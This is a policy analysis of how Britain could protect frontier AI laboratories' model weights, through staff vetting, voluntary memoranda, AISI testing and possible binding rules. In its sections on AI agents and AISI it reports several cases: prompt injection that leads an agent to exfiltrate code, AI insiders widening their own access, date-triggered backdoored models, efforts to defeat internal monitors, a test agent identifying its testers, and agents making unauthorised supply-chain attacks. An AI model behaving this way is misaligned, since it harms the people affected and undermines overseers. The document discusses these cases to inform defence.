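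#### Whether any of this already happens

The public record can't show how many laboratory staff hold British clearances, and the three companies could have dozens of vetted people in London or none. ISAC's guide forbids companies from declaring their IPSA status in public-facing material, and ministers don't discuss individual vetting cases. A job advertisement requiring SC would be reasonable evidence that a company expected to do classified work, but it would not identify the sponsor or show that the government had cleared anyone.

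#### A possible opening in the criteria

The government's guidance might allow wider vetting, because Security Check (SC) clearance is also for people who don't work with SECRET material but could directly or indirectly cause the same degree of damage. A researcher who could copy the weights of a model that can break into corporate networks seems to fit that description quite well.

The Developed Vetting (DV) criteria are a loose precedent because they cover people with frequent, uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, the most dangerous quantities of substances such as plutonium. The government therefore already vets people for access to dangerous materials as well as sensitive information.

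However, the guidance lets the department responsible for a post decide whether it requires vetting, and no department is responsible for a research post at a private company working on its own product. Security laws also give officials a say in who works in the nuclear industry, but AI developers have no equivalent. To apply the "same degree of damage" line to the laboratories, a department would first need some formal relationship with them.

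### Why a department might sponsor laboratory staff

The strongest reason to give laboratory staff security clearance is so that MI5 can warn them about specific threats. Suppose MI5 learned from a source inside a foreign intelligence service that the service was trying to place someone in a London laboratory through a particular recruitment agency. Naming the agency to an uncleared manager might endanger the source. MI5 could give a general warning about false applicants, but the laboratory will already know about that risk.

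A security manager with SC clearance could read the report in a government building, go back to the office, find out who had applied through the agency, and look more closely at what they had been doing.

Laboratories can receive much useful information without having vetted staff. The NCSC, for example, can often tell a company which internet addresses a group of hackers is using without revealing how it knows. Vetting matters more when the information is about people and intentions, because the detail that makes a warning useful may also reveal its source.

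A one-off warning may not require vetting, because someone with only BPSS can have exceptional, supervised access to SECRET material if the security team authorises it in writing. But officials would be reluctant to rely on an exception every few weeks, and vetting takes time, so it makes sense to clear a few people before a crisis.

After a classified briefing, a cleared security manager in London might know that the company should delay a launch or suspend an employee, but be unable to tell an uncleared executive in California why. Briefings would change little unless the laboratory had a cleared person with enough authority to act, or an American parent that trusted its London manager's word.

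In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published a report on what might follow the current method of improving AI, which depends heavily on larger models and more chips. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, reports that CETaS identified 15 emerging approaches and recommended a standing group to assess AI for national security. CETaS also called for more secure channels for sharing information between government, frontier laboratories and trusted partners.

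CETaS's main concern was that Britain could miss an important change in the technology, so the most valuable information would probably go from the laboratories to the government. Threat briefings go the other way, but the same channel could carry both. The laboratories might be more willing to discuss unreleased research if they got useful warnings in return.

As Horton describes it, the recommendation doesn't specify who would sponsor laboratory staff. A secure channel could start with commercially confidential discussions at OFFICIAL, which need no formal clearance. But if the government wanted to share SECRET intelligence through it regularly, the laboratories would need vetted staff, and a department would have to take responsibility for them.

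### Twenty security staff or 500 researchers

To see how the two aims differ in practice, suppose a laboratory has 20 security staff in London who would benefit from classified briefings and 500 researchers there who can access model weights. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any of the three companies.

If a department sponsored the 20 for SC and UKSV worked at its February 2024 rate, about 19 would have a decision within 25 days. The sponsor's reason for each could simply be that the person will regularly see SECRET reports about threats to the laboratory. With 20 vetted people, the laboratory would also just reach the minimum for IPSA, though it would still need the defence contract and the British director.

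At the same rate, about 480 of the 500 researchers would get a decision within 25 days, and 20 would wait longer. UKSV could probably cope, because it already handles more than 230,000 cases a year (Markson, 2025, *UK Security Vetting hits new modernisation milestone with move to cloud*) and 500 more would add about 0.2%.

DV would take much more work. About 33 of the 500 would wait more than 95 days, and the applicants' interviews alone would take about 1,500 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. OpenAI's British staff cost it an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. At that rate, a new researcher who could do nothing useful for 95 days would cost the company about £600,000 over that period. In practice the company would find the researcher other work, but a rival that didn't require DV would find it easier to recruit such people.

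Vetting is also harder when the workforce is international. If 200 of the 500 had moved to Britain in the past five years, UKSV might have too little British history to assess many of them. A laboratory that allowed only vetted staff to access model weights could lose a large part of its research team for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

The main obstacle is finding a sponsor. Nobody could certify that all 500 researchers need access to government secrets, because they don't. Faster vetting would not change that. The government would have to decide that access to certain model weights is enough to justify vetting staff, and name a department to sponsor them.

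### What vetting would leave to the company

Even if a department sponsored some of the researchers, clearance would not decide who could use the weights. Vetting gives the government a basis for refusing someone access to government material. A laboratory can also restrict access to its own models, but it does so under its own policies and employment contracts. British vetting rules would not require it to refuse an uncleared researcher.

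A company that insisted on clearance anyway could face claims of indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if the rule mostly excluded recent immigrants. The Act has an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but a company would find it harder to rely on this if no official had asked for them. Limiting access to people whose current work requires it would probably be safer legally and better for security.

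If a researcher who already works with the weights applies for SC to join a government project and is refused, the company would have to decide whether to let them keep working with its most valuable model, perhaps without knowing what the government's concern was. The researcher can appeal within the organisation that made the decision and then to an independent panel, but may receive only part of the reasons. The company might know even less.

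Clearance doesn't guarantee that someone will remain reliable, as UKSV's guidance makes clear. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) notes that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. Deliberate infiltration is less common. Monitoring and supporting staff after vetting is therefore at least as important as the initial checks, and a laboratory can do this for all its staff without a sponsor.

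Martin and Mercer, of Coventry University and the Alan Turing Institute, also admit that many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is becoming a risk. Vetting 500 researchers would probably catch some people with obvious problems, but it is unlikely to find a careful spy with a clean financial history.

#### AI agents with staff access

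Vetting also does not cover AI agents, which AI laboratories are especially likely to use. These systems carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code, running experiments and searching internal documents, and may need the same access as the researcher who assigned the task. An agent asked to find out why a training run failed, for example, could need access to training code, internal records and the partly trained weights.

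Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition applies equally well to an AI system if "person" is replaced with "entity". An AI insider could have access to far more information than a human colleague, because organisations use these systems to process large amounts of data quickly. It might also gain access over time, for example by persuading a systems manager that it can't finish a task without it.

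An outsider could gain an insider's access by hiding instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. If the agent then sent out training code through a researcher's account, the company's records might show the researcher, a vetted employee, as the sender. Checking the researcher's credit history and interviewing them would not prevent this.

Very little of the vetting process could apply to the agent itself. It has no criminal record, previous employer or referees to check. IPSA covers workers, so the company would not have to report on its agents. NPSA's current definition of an insider, which Martin and Mercer quote, also begins with "any person".

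They do see one advantage over people, since a company can test an AI system repeatedly and might evaluate one in a day. But in one of their own examples, researchers trained models to start behaving maliciously on a certain date, and some of the deception survived attempts to remove it. A test before that date could miss the problem, much as vetting can miss an employee whom a foreign service will recruit next year.

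Access controls are therefore more useful than anything like a clearance. The laboratory could give each AI agent its own account, so that its actions don't appear under a researcher's name, and let it reach only the files it needs for its task. Martin and Mercer consider it a bare minimum to limit the quiet growth of an AI system's access, and warn that no access controls are watertight. The company could also require a person to approve any attempt to copy the most sensitive weights. That person would need to understand the request well enough to judge whether to refuse it, whether or not they held SC.

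## The case for voluntary agreements and advice

Britain relies on cooperation to protect a laboratory's model weights when no classified contract covers them. The government signs non-binding agreements with the companies, tests their models with their permission, and gives advice they can ignore. Supporters argue that companies share more with the government because sharing is voluntary.

### Why ministers prefer cooperation

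Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government "encouraged" leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It did not order them to. AISI's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to respond to it effectively. On this view, officials can learn about the technology most quickly by working with the people who build it. In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the more practical argument that working directly with developers lets the government find and fix weaknesses before many people use a model, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

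Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of cooperation with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that began as consultation and grew into regular testing. Anthropic gave the government testers models with no safeguards, models with all of them, early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and documents listing weaknesses it already knew about. At critical stages, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily. One method the testers found for getting past the filters led Anthropic to redesign them instead of fixing the single flaw.

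OpenAI gave similar help. Both companies supplied tools and details of their safeguards that they don't publish, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

A law could require a company to hand over its list of known weaknesses, but officials would first have to know that the list existed and describe it precisely enough that the company's lawyers could not send something less useful. A company that wants the testers to succeed will offer the list without being asked. This is the best argument for the voluntary approach, and it applies to security as well as to safety testing. A laboratory that suspected a foreign intelligence service had approached one of its researchers might tell a trusted adviser early, but wait until it was certain before telling a regulator that could fine it.

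However, Anthropic is describing its own good behaviour, and companies have other reasons to cooperate. They get free expert testing, they look responsible, and they may hope to persuade ministers that regulation is unnecessary. If that last reason matters much, the voluntary system works partly because Parliament could legislate instead, and a government that promised never to do so would probably get less help.

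### The three memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the government's behalf. The table compares the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). OpenAI (2025) named the people who signed its agreement.

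| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 February 2025 | Published 21 July 2025 | Published 11 December 2025 |
| Company named as the party | Anthropic, with no address or legal form | OpenAI, with no address or legal form | Google LLC, of Mountain View, California |
| Signed by | Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei | Peter Kyle and Sam Altman | Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis |
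| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| Model access for AISI | Not mentioned; existing joint research continues | Not mentioned; may include a new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Clause on protecting weights | None | None | None |
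| Clause on protecting sites or staff | None | None | None |

The agreements are mainly about economic growth and public services. OpenAI's agreement covers AI in government departments and possible British data centres. Google DeepMind's offers British scientists early access to the company's research tools and proposes a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

Of the memoranda, Anthropic's comes closest to protective security, with a line about exploring ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI. That could cover chips and data centres, but the memorandum gives no further detail. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a clause requiring the parties to follow privacy law for shared data. Privacy law protects information about people, so the clause would do little to protect model weights.

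Google DeepMind's memorandum is the most specific of the three. It is the only one with an end date, about December 2028, and the only one that promises AISI access to models. Its legal party is Google LLC, the American company, which it calls "Google DeepMind" throughout. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company whose directors appear at Companies House, is not a party.

A promise from Google LLC may be more useful than one from a British subsidiary. Google LLC is much more likely to control how the whole group stores Gemini's weights, so its promise could cover copies in California as well as London. The drawback is that British officials would have to rely on goodwill alone to enforce a promise made by a company based in another country. Hassabis, who signed for Google DeepMind, has since given up day-to-day management.

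Anthropic also refers to an agreement with AISI that is separate from the memoranda, and OpenAI describes itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both AISI and CAISI. These agreements may well contain rules on how the testers must protect what they receive, but because their purpose is testing, they are less likely to cover how the companies must protect their own weights.

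### What AISI does for security

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and passes its findings to the companies so they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. AISI said then that developers kept working with it because its tests were rigorous and based on real risks. It can also work quickly. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star.

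Government testers also have knowledge that private testers lack. In 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that government testers are especially able to use information about national security risks in their tests. For example, an official who knows which attack methods a hostile state is using can check whether a model would help with them.

Because these tests concern misuse, a company could do well on them and still have poor protection against theft. If an attacker had stolen the password of an engineer who could download the weights, AISI might test the model for months without finding out.

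AISI's tests help security indirectly, because a laboratory needs to know which of its models would be most dangerous if stolen. If AISI found that an unreleased model could break into corporate networks, the company could keep the weights on fewer machines and let fewer people use them.

AISI has also begun to examine systems inside the companies. In July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat frontier AI companies' internal monitors, according to its blog. Such monitors typically check what AI agents are doing, so they could catch an agent copying files it had no reason to touch. In October AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to develop them. If those practices come to include protecting weights, AISI would be advising on the problem that the memoranda leave out.

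The research agreement between AISI and Google DeepMind, which accompanied the December 2025 memorandum, has other priorities. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and two initial topics: how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and how AI affects the economy. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, add a third, whether a model can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions.

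None of the three topics is about theft, but the agreement still matters for security. Isaac and Larter, writing for Google DeepMind, say it gives AISI access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas. AISI therefore holds, or can reach, some of what a foreign spy would look for at King's Cross.

The arrangement also depends on good relations with Washington. Anthropic developed its safeguards with both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, and the two governments have promised a closer partnership and staff exchanges in a technology agreement, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. AISI has much more money than CAISI, which will receive about $10 million in 2026. But that money doesn't guarantee access, because the models belong to American companies and the US government has asked for models to be withheld from AISI.

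### Protecting what the companies share

Sharing more with testers increases what someone could steal from them. In 2023, for example, Meta gave LLaMA, a model then under development, to approved outside researchers. The whole model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, where Meta could no longer control it.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use this case to argue for common rules on outside access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, after three online workshops in late 2025. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI laboratories. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders can see, supported the project, although the paper argues for more outside testing as well as safer testing.

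The framework covers private testing companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and was not written for AISI, but AISI's testers receive much the same things and face many of the same threats.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words, or train it further on new examples. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. Judging by Anthropic's account, AISI had at least grey-box access to some of the company's systems.

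The paper's Access–Risk Matrix then rates the ways an attacker could exploit each kind of thing a tester might reach. A risk is high if the access is a main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps significantly, and low if it helps only a little. The table shows the three risks closest to the theft of a company's secrets and leaves out the tools connected to a model, which have no rating for these risks.

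| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding the model from its methods | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | Low |
| The model's insides, to read | High | Medium | High |
| The model's insides, to change | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Settings and hidden instructions | Not applicable | Not applicable | Medium |
| Training data and methods | Not applicable | High | High |
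| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

Giving a tester access only to a model's answers still carries some risk of theft. An attacker who took over the tester's account could ask a very large number of questions and train a cheaper model on the replies, a method called distillation. The row on test results is probably the most relevant to AISI. A good tester produces a list of ways past a model's safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker who had no copy of the weights.

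The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. The matrix is therefore better for deciding which precautions to discuss than for calculating how likely a theft is.

The paper recommends precautions that are mostly familiar from other kinds of security. The developer could let testers use the weights inside a sealed computing environment from which they can't export files. Testers' accounts could expire automatically when the work ends. Both sides could keep records of each session, and contracts could require testers to report breaches and destroy the data afterwards. The paper also recommends security screening for testers' staff. AISI could presumably put its staff through government vetting, which would give it an advantage over most private testers. Government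 research on secure computing might eventually strengthen the sealed environments.

A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why these precautions matter for government testers too. AISI says that in April 2026 its staff put an open-source AI agent inside a restricted test environment on its research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred the identity of one of the people involved and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

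Later in the year AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI's follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. AISI also described recent changes to the security of its tests and admitted that more work remained.

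The incident was a failure to contain a model, which is different from losing a developer's secrets. But a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would reasonably ask whether an environment that failed to contain an AI agent could stop a human attacker from getting in. AISI's openness about what went wrong should help reassure companies, because it lets them judge the repairs better.

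### What NPSA could offer

AISI specialises in models, and NPSA in buildings and people. Besides its advice on job applicants and sensitive datasets, NPSA's AI guidance recommends software that learns the normal activity on a company's systems and detects anything unusual. In a laboratory, such software might flag a researcher who suddenly began copying the weights of an unreleased model, having never needed them before. NPSA also recommends a board of security, technical and legal staff to oversee a company's use of AI, and warns about employees using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. For example, an engineer might paste secret training code into another company's chatbot.

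The advice is sensible but too general to show what a well-protected laboratory should look like. For cyber security it refers readers to the National Cyber Security Centre and to a separate government code of practice.

People who want more government involvement sometimes suggest "NPSA oversight" of the laboratories, which could mean several things. In the weakest version, an NPSA adviser would regularly visit the King's Cross offices and recommend improvements, such as moving sensitive meetings to windowless rooms. The company would decide whether to follow the advice. This fits NPSA's present role and would need no new powers.

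A company could also agree to let NPSA review its sites every year and tell ministers whether the company had acted on the recommendations. This would be slightly closer to oversight, because the government would learn if a laboratory kept ignoring serious warnings. A memorandum could include this promise, but the company could withdraw from it at any time.

If oversight meant a right to enter a laboratory, demand changes and punish refusal, it would need a contract or a new law. It would also change how companies deal with NPSA. A security manager might tell an adviser that contractors had been sharing passes, but hesitate to tell an inspector who could fine the company.

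A 2025 report on university research shows another way to make people more likely to follow advice. CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, led the report, *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, with academics from Cardiff University. According to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), the team concluded that foreign states were likely to see British AI research as a particularly valuable target, that awareness of the risks varied between universities, and that researchers had few incentives to follow the government's existing advice.

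The report made 13 recommendations. CETaS wanted DSIT, with NPSA's support, to issue regular guidance on which foreign institutions were too risky to fund or work with. It also wanted more money for the government team that helps academics check their research partners, and tailored support from NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre for publishers, journals and other research bodies, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*.

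CETaS proposed that universities should have to give new staff and postgraduate researchers NPSA-accredited security training to qualify for grant funding. This may be the most important recommendation for the laboratories. NPSA would still have no power to punish anyone, but a university that ignored its advice would lose grant funding.

The London laboratories don't depend on research grants, so the government would have to influence them through something else they want. OpenAI's memorandum mentions taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI data centres. DSIT has also selected Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Ministers could ask for an NPSA review before they approve such a project or sign such a contract. Under Google DeepMind's memorandum, taking part in the agreement will neither help nor harm the company in competitions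 for government work, so for Google the condition would have to be in the competition's own rules.

The CETaS findings also weaken the case for relying on advice alone, since academics already had guidance and many apparently did little with it. Companies have more reason to follow advice, because a stolen model costs them money, whereas academics build careers by publishing their work. But if a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A laboratory that spent on security only what its own losses justified would therefore spend too little, even if it followed good advice and acted in good faith.

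### Independence, inspection and evidence

Critics of the voluntary approach doubt that the AI Security Institute (AISI) can be independent of companies whose cooperation it needs. A developer that disliked a critical report could send its next model late, or not at all. AISI's parent department also wants the same companies to invest in Britain and build public services. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* made a similar objection to OpenAI's memorandum, arguing that regulators who came to depend on a company's tools might be more inclined to favour it. AISI says some of its senior staff used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That experience helps them understand the technology, but they may also sympathise with former colleagues.

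AISI's defenders can point to its public funding and its willingness to publish results that embarrass AI companies. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Its report on Mythos 5 was also unflattering to Anthropic. Engadget noted that the memorandum leaves ministers free to choose one of OpenAI's competitors.

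These are good reasons to trust AISI's reports on how models behave. They give less reason to expect it to publicly criticise a company for protecting its model weights poorly, since that has not been its job. AISI also depends on access, and would do so even if all its employees were completely impartial.

Another objection is that nobody in the voluntary system has the power to inspect. AISI sees what the companies choose to show it, and NPSA visits if they invite it. If a laboratory discovered that someone had copied the weights of its newest model from a machine in London, the three memoranda contain no provision for telling the British government. The laboratory might do so anyway, but its lawyers and American parent would probably discuss it first, and those hours could be important to MI5.

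Supporters reply that a legal right to inspect can achieve less than it appears to. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, commits the companies that sign it to give outside testers "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about what that means. Inspectors without technical knowledge could also miss an important weakness that a cooperative engineer could show them.

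This reply works well for companies that want help, but it doesn't deal with those that are careless, short of money or under pressure to release a model before their rivals. Specific security promises in the next memoranda could narrow the gap. Each company could agree to be reviewed annually by NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, to report any suspected theft of weights within a day, and to name a person in London with the authority to act on a warning. None of this would need legislation, and ministers would learn something useful if a company refused.

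Critics also point out that the public has little evidence of how well the laboratories protect their models. The memoranda don't require the companies to report on it, and AISI's published tests measure other things. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says that conventional measures such as physical security are as fundamental to protecting frontier AI as to protecting ordinary software. But this general advice doesn't show what any company has done in London.

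There is some public evidence of the danger. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. They accused him of stealing information about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The case suggests that an insider at one of the three companies could take valuable secrets, but it doesn't show how secure the London offices are.

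Secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help anyone planning to get past them. Binding rules wouldn't necessarily inform the public better, because companies already have to keep a Facility Security Clearance out of their publicity. But officials know which cleared sites have passed inspection. Under the present voluntary arrangements, ministers may not know how well a laboratory protects its weights unless the company has chosen to tell them.

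Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers could share information about security incidents through an industry group, perhaps modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist material online. That would help them learn from one another's mistakes without revealing their weaknesses to the public or to thieves. The government could go slightly further and publish the date of each company's latest security review and whether the company had accepted the main recommendations, but keep the recommendations secret.

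## The case for binding security requirements

Ministers could ask the laboratories for firmer security promises in the next memoranda, but a company could refuse, or agree and later withdraw. People who want binding rules see this as a serious weakness, because a laboratory can have sound commercial reasons to spend less on security than the public would want.

### Why a laboratory might spend too little

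Suppose a security measure would cost a laboratory £50 million a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 3% to 1%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company £1 billion in lost business and everyone else £9 billion, mostly through cyberattacks. The measure would reduce the company's expected losses by £20 million a year, so the company would sensibly not buy it, even though it would reduce the combined expected losses of the company and the public by £200 million a year. These figures are invented, but the same gap between the company's benefit and the total benefit appears whenever outsiders bear most of the harm.

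Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that companies racing to build better models may see security as a cost that slows them down. If Anthropic spent three months moving its research onto isolated machines and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic could lose customers to a better OpenAI model. A British rule that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage, but both could still lose customers to rivals with no office in Britain.

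The argument against binding requirements is that laboratories already have strong reasons to protect models that are expensive to train, and the money and skill to do it. Several have published security policies. Mitch and colleagues reply that these policies aren't binding and differ in the controls they promise and in when a model becomes dangerous enough to need them.

A strong commercial interest in protecting a model also doesn't prevent every lapse. Mythos was the model that Anthropic had most reason to guard, but according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach it on the day of its limited launch in April 2026. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, and one lapse doesn't prove that Anthropic spent too little.

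Mitch and colleagues admit that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electricity, has little record of security failures that badly harmed the public. This is the main weakness in the case for rules, so how strong the case seems depends on how dangerous one expects a stolen model to be.

### What the criminal law already covers

Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without permission, either on behalf of a foreign power or intending to benefit one. The offence applies only if the person knows, or ought to know, that they have no permission. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

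The Act defines a trade secret as information that would lose commercial value if it became generally known and that its owner would be expected to protect. The weights of an unreleased model would almost certainly qualify, as would valuable training methods. If a researcher in London copied either for a foreign intelligence service, prosecutors would have a suitable charge.

The definition applies even if the owner doesn't protect the information, which helps prosecutors but gives a careless laboratory no reason to improve.

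The offence also has limited reach abroad, because it covers a theft outside the UK only if a British person or company possesses or controls the secret. If hackers copied Gemini's weights from a Google data centre in the US, the offence might not apply, even if researchers in London had helped to train the model. The Act may deter a researcher who lives in London, but it does little to deter hackers who work for a foreign state, because they rarely appear in a British court.

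### The nearest proposals

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to extend site clearance (List X) to laboratories that hold no government secrets. Any "List X for AI" is therefore pieced together from proposals that had other aims.

The proposal from inside the industry that came closest to binding requirements was Hassabis's in July 2026, when he still ran Google DeepMind day to day. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Laboratories would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of 2026, according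 to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis also listed practices that resemble British protective security, including strong internal cyber security and vetting of key personnel. But laboratories would only be "encouraged" to adopt them. His plan would eventually make model testing compulsory but leave the protection of weights voluntary.

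Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something stricter, a US federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That power would help against misuse by customers but would do much less against theft, because a spy could take a model's weights months before the company was ready to release it.

The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain's AISI to become an independent regulator. Its brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes licences for developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, for large data centres, and for companies that build applications on a licensed model. Data centres would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, which could make it harder to run a stolen model in Britain. But the brief contains no duty to prevent theft of model weights,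 inspect laboratory sites or vet staff. It also doesn't specify whether a company with a London office would need a licence to train a model abroad.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. The bill was meant to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, and the government's deadline to reply passed without any commitment. The committee's inquiry covered the regulation needed to safeguard rights when people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. A bill on those lines could easily become law without protecting any AI model from spies. The same is true of the bill that Holmes (2026) proposed in February in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*. Lord Holmes, a member of the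 House of Lords, wants general principles that apply to all uses of AI.

### Where British legislation stands

The government's election manifesto included a commitment on the safety of frontier models. A witness told the human rights committee that the consultation on the promised bill had slipped, and that the government meant the bill to deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament transcript). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

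That month Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, replied that his announcement included no new powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week after the speech, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed rules and consultation are to follow.

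Commentators disagree about how much power the bill would give ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complained in November, after MPs had debated the bill, that it gave ministers too little power. He wrote that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not immediately give an example. Miller's company works on AI security, so he has an interest in wider rules.

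If Miller is right, the clause probably wouldn't apply to an employee who carried a copy of the weights out of King's Cross, because no AI agent would be involved. Officials could inspect the laboratory if Smith is right, but neither Miller nor Smith describes a duty to guard model weights.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that frontier AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected. He has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards, but he asked companies to be transparent rather than requiring it (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

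### What American security rules suggest

Britain could learn from the US, which has imposed security rules on private companies in several industries. Mitch and colleagues compared seven such schemes and also drew lessons from FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security.

| American scheme | What it protects | Why companies comply | What the study found |
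|---|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified material held by contractors | They want classified contracts | Companies can opt out by giving up the work |
| Defence cyber security clause | Sensitive defence information on contractors' systems | Their contracts require it | Contractors certified themselves, but audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |
| FedRAMP | Federal data in cloud services | They want federal customers | Delays led some agencies to use unapproved services |
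| Chemical facility standards | Sites with dangerous chemicals | The law required it until 2023 | Officials left the cyber guidance unrevised for over a decade |
| Nuclear regulation | Reactors and nuclear material | They need a licence to operate | The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence |
| Electricity grid standards | The power network | The law requires it | Some companies ignored the rules when they were voluntary |
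| Payment card standards | Card data | The card industry requires it | Some certified companies had serious weaknesses |
| Health privacy rules | Patient records | The law requires it | Investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |

The National Industrial Security Program is the American counterpart of List X and has the same gap, since it binds only companies that want classified work.

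The electricity scheme is probably the best parallel for the laboratories, because an industry that knew its own systems well still found that it needed the law to deal with careless members. The scheme began as a voluntary arrangement after a huge blackout in 1965. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and the industry body that ran the scheme asked for legal powers. Congress provided them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

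Mitch and colleagues found that a successful scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, independent checks and enforcement. They sketch a mandatory scheme for AI, in which developers of the largest models would submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and face inspections and simulated attacks by government hackers. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and be capped at a share of revenue. They expect this scheme to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden.

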